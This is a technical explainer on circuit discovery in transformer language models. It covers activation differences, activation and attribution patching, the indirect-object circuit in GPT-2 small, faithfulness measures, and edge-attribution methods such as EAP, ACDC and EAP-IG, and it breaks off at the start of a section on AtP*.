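# Circuit discovery in language models by attributing activation differences to components

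## Components, circuits and activation differences

Circuit discovery by attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a language model make it treat two kinds of token differently. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. The many intermediate numbers it computes along the way are called activations. These differ, for example, between animate and inanimate verbs, or between a prompt whose right answer is "Mary" and a matched prompt whose right answer is "John". Attribution divides such a difference among the parts of the model that produced it. The parts with the highest attribution scores form the proposed circuit.

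Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) follows the field's usual definition of a circuit as a small subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour. An attribution score, however, is computed without intervening on the model, by recording its activations and doing arithmetic on them. A high score is therefore a reason to suspect that a component helps cause the behaviour, but confirming this requires an experiment on the model.

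### The residual stream as a sum

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Heads, MLPs and single neurons all count as components.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the components connect. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token and its position. Every head and MLP then takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it, and nothing else happens to the stream. So at any layer ℓ

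$$x^{(\ell)} = e + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} o_c$$

where *e* is the embedding and *o_c* is the output of component *c*.

An attention layer's output can be written as a sum over its heads, though this is not obvious from the usual description of a transformer. In that description, the layer concatenates its heads' results and multiplies them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product then equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. An MLP's output is a similar sum. Each neuron contributes its activation times its own fixed output vector, and the block as a whole adds a constant, which cancels in any difference.

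Now run the model on two inputs and subtract one stream from the other:

$$\Delta x^{(\ell)} = \Delta e + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta o_c$$

This is exact. It also holds for averages, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the two runs can be replaced by the means of two token sets. The term Δ*e*, which is easy to forget, is zero if both prompts have the same token at the same position. If the tokens being compared differ, part of the difference exists before any component has acted.

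### A component's share of a difference

The difference Δ*x* is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and so is each Δ*o_c*. To get one number per component, choose a target direction *d* and measure how far the component's change goes along it:

$$s_c = \Delta o_c \cdot \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) scores components with this formula, using a direction obtained from answer tokens. It first multiplies the direction by the component's output matrix to work in the component's own space, which gives the same dot product. Because dot products are linear, the scores add up to the projection of the whole difference on *d*. When *d* is the direction of the difference itself, they add up to its length. *DePass* (2025) projects the parts of a hidden state on a direction at any layer the researcher picks, not only the last.

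In a two-dimensional example, three components write to the stream, and the embedding is the same in both conditions. The target direction is the total difference between the conditions, (2, −2), scaled to length one, which gives (0.71, −0.71).

| Component | Output in condition 1 | Output in condition 2 | Change | Share of the difference | Raw score in condition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 2.12 |
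| Head B | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.83 |
| MLP | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −2) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Sum | (8, 0) | (6, 2) | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Head A and the MLP each contribute 1.41, half of the total length of 2.83, although their changes have no dimension in common. Head B contributes nothing, because it adds the same amount along the target direction in both conditions. A ranking by raw output would still put B first, since in condition 1 it adds more along that direction than either of the others. Only the subtraction shows that B cannot be the reason the model treats the two conditions differently, though removing B might well do the model serious damage.

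Real models contain a great deal of B. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) ran the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", and applied the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate residual stream by the model's output matrix to show which tokens score highest at that layer. At the middle layers, both prompts gave the same function words, such as "not" and "more". The difference between the two residual streams gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 onwards. Likewise, a single head's output in one run may project to a jumble of tokens, while the difference between its outputs in two runs projects to tokens that are easy to interpret.

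However, subtracting one run's activations from the other's cancels only what the two runs share. When Tuomi put the first word of the cold-dog prompt in lower case and left the other prompt unchanged, the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12. The change in capitalization had nothing to do with food, but it produced a large activation difference because activations at the first token are about twenty times their usual size. Attribution cannot distinguish intended differences from accidental ones, so it assigns both to components.

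The shares also depend on the choice of direction. If the direction had been (1, 0), head A's share would have been 2 and the MLP's would have been 0. A share is negative when the component's change runs against the direction, so a small total can be the sum of two large shares of opposite sign.

### Direct contribution and total effect

A share of this kind measures a component's direct contribution, which is what its own output adds to the stream. But components also affect one another. Suppose that the MLP in the example takes head A's output as input and changes only because A changed. If A's output in condition 1 is set back to (1, 0), the MLP's output also returns to (0, 1), and the whole difference of 2.83 disappears. A's total effect is therefore 2.83, although its direct contribution is 1.41. For the MLP, both are 1.41. The total effects sum to 4.24, which is more than the difference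 of 2.83, so they cannot serve as shares. The direct contributions do sum to the difference, but A's is only half the effect that an experiment would measure.

In a large model, the total effect can instead be smaller than the direct effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For the direct effect, they multiplied a layer's output by the model's output matrix. For the total effect, they replaced that output with its value on other prompts and let the change run through the rest of the model. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although breaking a layer would be expected to harm the layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. Later layers had compensated for part of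 the loss by changing their own outputs, which is self-repair.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found something similar for single components when it studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It identified 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, whose direct effects recovered almost all of the model's performance. Their total effects followed their direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had markedly smaller total effects.

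Attribution has to follow edges to credit a component for its effects through other components. An edge is a connection through which one component's output feeds another's input. Edges can be followed because the input of a later head is a sum of earlier outputs in the residual stream. Saurez and colleagues divide that input among the earlier components with the same kind of dot product, then pass credit back from the last layer to the first. They consider only the final token position and ignore the rescaling of the stream between layers, so the indirect part of the score is more approximate than the direct part.

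### Activation patching and ablation

Intervening on the model is the surer way to measure a total effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate activation patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved value. The experimenter measures how much this changes the scores of "Rome" and "Paris", and repeats the process for every component of interest. Usually, the prompt that elicits the behaviour under study is called clean, and a matched prompt with a different answer is called corrupted.

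Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that takes its input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, restoring A or B alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, so the sufficiency test finds only C, while the necessity test finds all three. If C can work with either input, as with redundant heads in real models, corrupting A or B alone in the clean run doesn't disrupt the behaviour, so the necessity test misses them, while the sufficiency test finds them.

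A sufficiency test also favors late components, because their saved activations already include the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe another toy circuit, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone is enough to restore the answer. The head is just as necessary, but only the necessity test detects it.

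Both tests trace only the difference between two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs, as head B did.

Patching takes a separate run for each component. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, few enough to patch individually, but they also have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. At that scale, researchers mostly use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients.

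Ablation removes a component's contribution. One form, resample ablation, overwrites an activation with its value on another input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a reference set of prompts. Noise ablation adds random noise to the embeddings and uses the resulting activations. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zeros and noise can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. Means and resampled values keep it closer to that range, but they delete only the information that varies across the reference set. If every prompt in the set calls for a name at the end, the average activation still contains the information that a name comes next.

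### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about attribution comes from one simple behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. IOI is appealing partly because most discovery methods need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and its sentences come from templates, so researchers can make a pair by changing the names. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field has long been confined to a few standard tasks because such pairs are laborious to build.

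The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the model's score for a next token before conversion to a probability, and the logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus that of the contrasting one, such as "Mary" minus "John". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends this measure because it can detect components that work against the correct answer. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. Ranking the two names correctly is easier than making the correct token the top prediction, which the same model did on 79.7% of prompts in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

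The logit difference also defines a target direction. The model's output matrix holds one vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. The target direction is the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", and the dot product of a component's output with this direction is the component's direct contribution to the logit difference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this direct logit difference attribution. It compares two answers within a single run, so it doesn't require subtracting activations from a second prompt.

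The model rescales the final stream before computing the logits. The scaling factor depends on the whole stream, so the contributions no longer add up exactly. McGrath and colleagues and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) both use the standard remedy, which is to hold the factor at its value from the actual run.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a single-layer model with two heads and no such rescaling on a symbolic version of the task, and it reached perfect accuracy. One head's output lay mostly along the sum of the vectors for the correct and incorrect names, and the other's lay mostly along their difference. The first head therefore raises the scores of both names, while the second raises the correct name's score relative to the incorrect one's.

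GPT-2 small needs far more components. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen receiver and holds all other heads at their original values. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name is the obvious answer. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists each head by layer and head number, and the positions refer to the example sentence.

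| Class | Heads | Active at | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one position on |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | attend to the token after the first "John" and give the same signal |
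| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | pass the signal on and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

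Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) mainly pass on the position of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. Wang and colleagues reversed these two signals separately and found that the resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. This account leaves out the MLPs. The model could do without most of them individually, but it failed when the researchers removed all of those after the first layer.

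The circuit also illustrates a limit of direct contributions. The name movers write to the stream at the final "to", from which the model computes its answer, so dividing the logit difference among components reveals them immediately. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", and what they write there reaches the final position only through later heads. Its direct contribution is therefore exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it.

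### Faithfulness

Once a method has proposed a circuit, the standard check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full one. Wang and colleagues made a simpler comparison. With everything outside their 26 heads mean-ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

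More than one circuit can score well. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced version of their circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. If a model has two parallel routes to the answer, either one alone will pass the test.

The score also depends heavily on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit, scores fell if they replaced activations with resampled values instead of means, or if they ablated at every token position instead of the positions the circuit specifies. Scores rose if they ablated edges instead of whole heads. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name by more than the full model does. Even under the original procedure, scores for individual sentences varied widely around the average,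 with some far above 100% and others below zero.

Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew in advance because a compiler had written its weights, which suggests that noisy measurement is not the cause. The transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge is not part of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros breaks the computation, which implies that the edge is part of the circuit.

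## Attribution patching on the indirect object task

In the 2023 blog post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed replacing the many runs of activation patching with an estimate that takes three passes through the model. The estimate uses a linear approximation of the model's response, which can work because a patch often changes an activation only slightly. Nanda tried the method on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the results could be compared with the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

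### The linear estimate

Take one activation, such as the output of one head at one position. Let *f*(*a*) be the logit difference when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with that activation set to *a*. Exact patching sets it to its clean value, runs the rest of the model and reports *f*(*a*_clean) − *f*(*a*_corr). A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx f(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

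so the estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat{E} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

Each entry of the gradient ∇*f* is the rate at which the logit difference would rise if the corresponding entry of the activation rose slightly and the others stayed the same. The expansion leaves out the terms that describe how the function curves, which causes the method's errors.

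Like a component's share of a difference, this score is an activation difference multiplied by a direction, which here is the gradient. Only the final rescaling and the output matrix come after the last MLP, so if the scaling factor stays fixed, the gradient there is the "Mary" minus "John" direction, scaled by that factor, and the score is the change in the MLP's direct contribution. For earlier components, the gradient also includes every path through later components, so the score estimates the total effect.

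In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, head A's output differed by (2, 0) between the conditions, and the MLP took that output as input. Let condition 2 be the corrupted run, and let the metric be the projection of the stream on the target direction (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the second entry of the MLP's output falls by 1 whenever the first entry of A's output rises by 1. Each unit of A's output then adds 0.71 to the metric directly and 0.71 through the MLP, so the gradient is 1.41. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 2.83, which is exactly A's total effect. But if the MLP's response is curved, so that its output falls by only 0.5 per unit near the starting point but by the same total amount over the full change, the gradient is 1.06 and the estimate is 2.12, while exact patching still gives 2.83.

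### Why three passes are enough

Backpropagation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, so a single backward pass from the logit difference gives the gradient at every activation in the model. Training uses backpropagation to get gradients for the weights, but attribution patching uses the activation gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. The activation differences come from two forward passes, one on each prompt. Computing each score then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

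A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, and patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered. For the largest models, *AtP* (2024) estimates that a full sweep of exact patches would take millions to billions of forward passes.

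Linearity also makes the scores additive within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers do not add up this way, because total effects can overlap.

### One prompt pair

Nanda's clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", and so calls for "John". On both prompts the metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has four steps:

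1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
3. Backpropagate from the logit difference of the corrupted run and save the gradient at each activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the name movers' attention to "John" on the clean prompt and to "Mary" on the corrupted one. The activation difference between the prompts includes this change. The gradient at the same point includes the effect on the name movers, which raise the logit of "Mary" when they attend less to "John". The head's score is the product of the activation difference and the gradient.

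The two prompts are identical before the second name, so every activation there has a difference of zero and therefore a score of zero. The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 act at those positions, so attribution patching on this prompt pair cannot detect them, even though they are part of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

GPT-2 small is biased towards "John", the more common name, by about 1 on the logit difference, a third of the total. Nanda recommends averaging the results for each pair with those obtained by swapping its clean and corrupted prompts, which cancels this bias. The pair's symmetry also makes large effects easy to misread. The logit difference goes from a negative value to the corresponding positive one, so a patch that only removes the preference for "John" covers half the distance.

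### Where the estimate matched exact patching

Nanda plotted the estimates against the exact effects. The two agreed well for head outputs and for the activations inside heads: the queries and keys (which determine where a head attends), the resulting attention patterns, and the values (which the head copies from the attended positions). The estimates were also good for whole attention layers and for every MLP after the first, but poor for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole.

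Much of the error in the estimates for the residual stream comes from the rescaling step, which brings the stream to a standard length before each component uses it. If the stream grows along its own direction, the rescaled version stays the same, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A single head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, as unrelated vectors are in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the rescaling hardly matters. But replacing the entire stream can move it a long way along its own direction, and the linear estimate doesn't include that movement. The rescaling made the estimates inaccurate even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected them to be nearly perfect because little besides the output matrix remains.

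The first MLP in GPT-2 small appears to act as an extension of the embedding, and later layers use its output where they might otherwise use the token's own vector. Tokens are discrete, so a point halfway between the vectors for "John" and "Mary" does not represent any name, and there is little reason to expect the logit difference to change steadily from one to the other.

The estimates were also wrong in showing the backup heads as important, since exact patching finds little effect. Over the full step from the corrupted to the clean activation, the changes in these heads' attention largely cancel, but the gradient reflects only the start of the step. Nanda considers this error partly an advantage because it helps identify redundant heads that exact patching would miss.

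An estimate that varies one activation at a time also misses effects that require two changes together. A name mover's attention depends on where the names are and which one occurs twice. The prompts in Nanda's pair differ only in which name occurs twice, so the estimate works. If the corrupted prompt were an unrelated sentence, the positions would differ too, and a patch that restored only one of the two would have little effect, whether exact or estimated.

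For these reasons, Nanda recommends attribution patching as a first search, followed by exact patching of the components with the highest scores. The second step can rule out a component with a wrongly high score in one extra run, but it does not retest components with wrongly low scores. A score can be wrongly low when the gradient is close to zero at the starting point, a problem that later variants try to fix.

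### From components to edges

A ranking of components does not show how they are connected. Path patching can test a connection, or edge, but the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Most of these edges end at heads. Each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and every component in an earlier layer feeds all three.

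Nanda extended the linear estimate to edges, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made it into an automatic method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let *u* be the upstream component, with output *z_u*, and *v* the downstream component, with input *x_v*. That input is a sum of earlier outputs. Patching the edge from *u* to *v* therefore changes *x_v* by exactly the change in *z_u*, and every other component still receives *u*'s original output. The score is

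$$s_{u \to v} = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} m$$

where *m* is the logit difference on the clean prompt. Syed and colleagues patch in the opposite direction from Nanda, putting corrupted values into the clean run, so an edge that supports the correct answer has a negative score.

The formula uses the gradient at *v*'s input and needs no separate gradient for the edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) explain in the published version of the paper that this works because *x_v* is a plain sum, so a small change to any term has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. All edges that end at the same input share one gradient, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for all inputs. *how to do patching fast* describes an equivalent implementation in which every edge has an adjustable mask. With all masks at zero, an edge's score is the gradient of the output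 with respect to its mask.

On Nanda's prompt pair, only a few pairs of heads had sizeable edge scores, and the highest-scoring edges included several from the circuit found by hand. Induction head 5.5 fed mostly S-inhibition heads. Two induction heads and duplicate-token head 3.0 strongly affected head 8.6 through its value input, and head 8.6 influenced the name movers through their queries. No edge into head 5.5 had a notable score, because the previous-token head that feeds it behaves identically on both prompts. Name mover 9.9 also affected the queries of later heads, especially the negative name movers. Nanda had not expected this and suggests that it may be part of the backup mechanism.

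### From edge scores to a circuit

Scores from one pair depend on its particular wording, so EAP averages over a dataset of pairs. Multiplying the activation differences by the gradients gives a number for every example, token position and vector dimension. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applied EAP to a non-transformer language model, sums these numbers over positions and dimensions, then averages over examples. This gives one score per edge but discards the position at which the edge is active, which the manually discovered IOI circuit specifies.

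Syed and colleagues then rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*. They use the absolute value because some edges work against the correct answer. On IOI, edges from the name movers had a mean score of −0.09, meaning that corrupting them tends to lower the logit difference. Edges from the negative name movers had a mean of +0.31, since corrupting them tends to raise it. As Hanna and colleagues point out, keeping only helpful edges would produce a circuit that performs better but omits heads the model uses. Edges from the earlier classes of head had means close to zero, although individual scores were well above or below it.

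The method does not determine *k*. The Mamba study used a binary search to find the smallest set of top edges that reached a chosen performance level, while Syed and colleagues reported results for every *k*. With a cutoff score of 0.077, their IOI subgraph contained heads from all seven of Wang and colleagues' classes. It also contained nearly all the MLPs and several heads that the hand-found circuit leaves out, such as 4.7 and 10.3. However, most edges with large scores were in the hand-found circuit, and only six edges outside it had scores above 0.25 in absolute value.

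### The comparison with ACDC

The leading method in 2023 was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced that spring in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full model and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their values on the corrupted prompt and measures how much each replacement increases the output's distance from the full model's output. If the increase is smaller than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

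ACDC runs a forward pass for every edge, and it tests most edges in a model that has already lost others, whereas EAP scores each edge with all the others intact. ACDC usually measures the change in output by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. EAP cannot use this measure because, before any patch, the divergence from the full model is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference.

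The comparison covered three tasks whose circuits researchers had found by hand: indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. In Docstring, a four-layer model without MLPs supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

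Syed and colleagues treated the hand-found circuit as correct. For each *k*, they calculated the proportion of the circuit's edges that EAP found and the proportion of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first against the second for every *k* gives a ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Varying ACDC's threshold gives a ROC curve for ACDC.

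EAP had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than. ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on Docstring, but EAP had a higher average. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested a gradient-based score for whole components, which is the same as attribution patching apart from an absolute value and some normalization. ACDC outperformed that score on IOI and Greater-Than, so part of EAP's advantage may come from scoring edges separately. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which introduced an alternative to both methods, also found that ACDC often took hours per circuit without achieving a better AUC. EAP was about as fast as the new method but slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than.

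EAP's win is surprising because it only approximates the kind of measurement that ACDC makes exactly. Syed and colleagues found that the approximation was not very good. On Docstring, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the line of best fit put the exact effects at about half the size of the estimates. The worst overestimates were for edges from the embedding. For one of these, they moved the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference rose quickly at first but ended only slightly higher, so the initial slope predicted far too large a change. They suggest that this happens because a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which fits Nanda's results for the first MLP.

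A ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important edges stay near the top. Syed and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimates only on Docstring, the one task on which EAP lost, because exact patching on GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on Docstring.

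### Overlap and faithfulness

The comparison scores methods by how closely they match circuits that people found by hand. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. A method that corrected these mistakes would score lower. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, are more favourable to this kind of test. They credit ACDC less for its algorithm than for the idea of automating circuit discovery and judging the results against known circuits, and say this idea has held up reasonably well.

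Hanna and colleagues raised a more serious objection, that a circuit can match the hand-found one and still fail to do the task. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit, and set every edge outside the EAP circuit to its corrupted value. The EAP circuit's faithfulness was 0%, while the corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

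Overlap counts all components or edges equally, but a circuit may depend entirely on one of them. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the embedding to the first MLP is often crucial. EAP missed it on subject-verb agreement, in which the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". Its circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of them also contained heads with no incoming edges. Such heads receive only corrupted input and can contribute nothing, so Hanna and colleagues deleted them before testing, which left no circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

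To find out how much of the problem came from the linear estimate, Hanna and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every edge and built circuits from those scores. On IOI, these circuits quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP's levelled off at about 0.6. Since only the scores differed, the linear estimate must account for much of that gap. On a task about gendered pronouns, the gap was smaller and disappeared in circuits of more than 500 edges. EAP's success in 2023 is therefore good evidence that it ranks known edges well with little compute, but weaker evidence that its circuits reproduce the behaviour.

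A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while being incomplete. Wang and colleagues' reduced circuit did so without the negative name movers, an omission that a comparison with their full circuit would reveal. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a hand-found circuit could test completeness, provided that the hand-found circuit is itself complete.

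## Better approximations and how they compare

Attribution patching uses the metric's gradient at a single point, so it fails where the metric has levelled off, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose the metric depends on one activation *a* through the function 1 − exp(−*a*), which rises steeply near zero and flattens just below 1. On the clean prompt *a* is 4, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run takes the metric from 0.98 to 0, an effect of −0.98. But the gradient at the clean point is only exp(−4), or 0.018, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives −0.07. A ranking by attribution would therefore put this activation near the bottom, even though the whole metric depends on it.

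Taking the gradient at the corrupted prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the gradient there is 1 and the estimate is −4, about four times the true size. Averaging the gradient at several points between the two values works better. At 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the gradients are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.03. Their average is 0.235, and multiplying it by −4 gives an estimate of −0.94.

### EAP-IG: averaging gradients along a path

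Hanna and colleagues built this remedy into edge attribution patching (EAP). They named the result EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring the input features of a network. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Mix the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, such as 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
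3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each mixture and save the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, average the gradients at the downstream component and multiply the average by the change in the upstream component's output.

With *K* mixtures, the score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

$$s_{u \to v} = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x_v} m\!\left(e^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{K}(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corr}})\right)$$

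where *e* stands for the embeddings of a whole prompt. Hanna and colleagues use five mixtures, so the cost is roughly five times that of EAP, however many edges the model has. This sum samples the end of each interval rather than its middle, which is less accurate when the curve is steep. On the example above, five such points would give −0.64.

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence as the measure of change, because the model's output on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs already differs from its clean output. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and often more so. Circuits built from exact patching scores did better than both on some tasks.

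In a real model, only the embeddings move in a straight line from corrupted to clean. The activations inside the model all change together, along whatever curves result. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that EAP-IG therefore measures how an edge contributes while everything changes at once, which differs from the effect of changing one component alone. To estimate the isolated effect, one can move a single head's activation along the path while holding everything else at its clean value. With enough steps, this gives the exact patching effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But at ten steps it takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes. The method is therefore useful for checking the accuracy of other approximations, but not for saving compute.

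Much of a straight path can also lie in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) followed one edge in the indirect object task and found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle steps were informative. Their method chooses each step by gradient descent, in the direction that moves the model's output towards its corrupted output fastest. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods at the same circuit size. However, it still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so on a bent path the score is no longer a true integral and is not guaranteed to match the total change.

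### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

*AtP\** examines important components that attribution patching scores near zero. It traces these false negatives to two causes and proposes a remedy for each. The method that combines both remedies is also called AtP\*.

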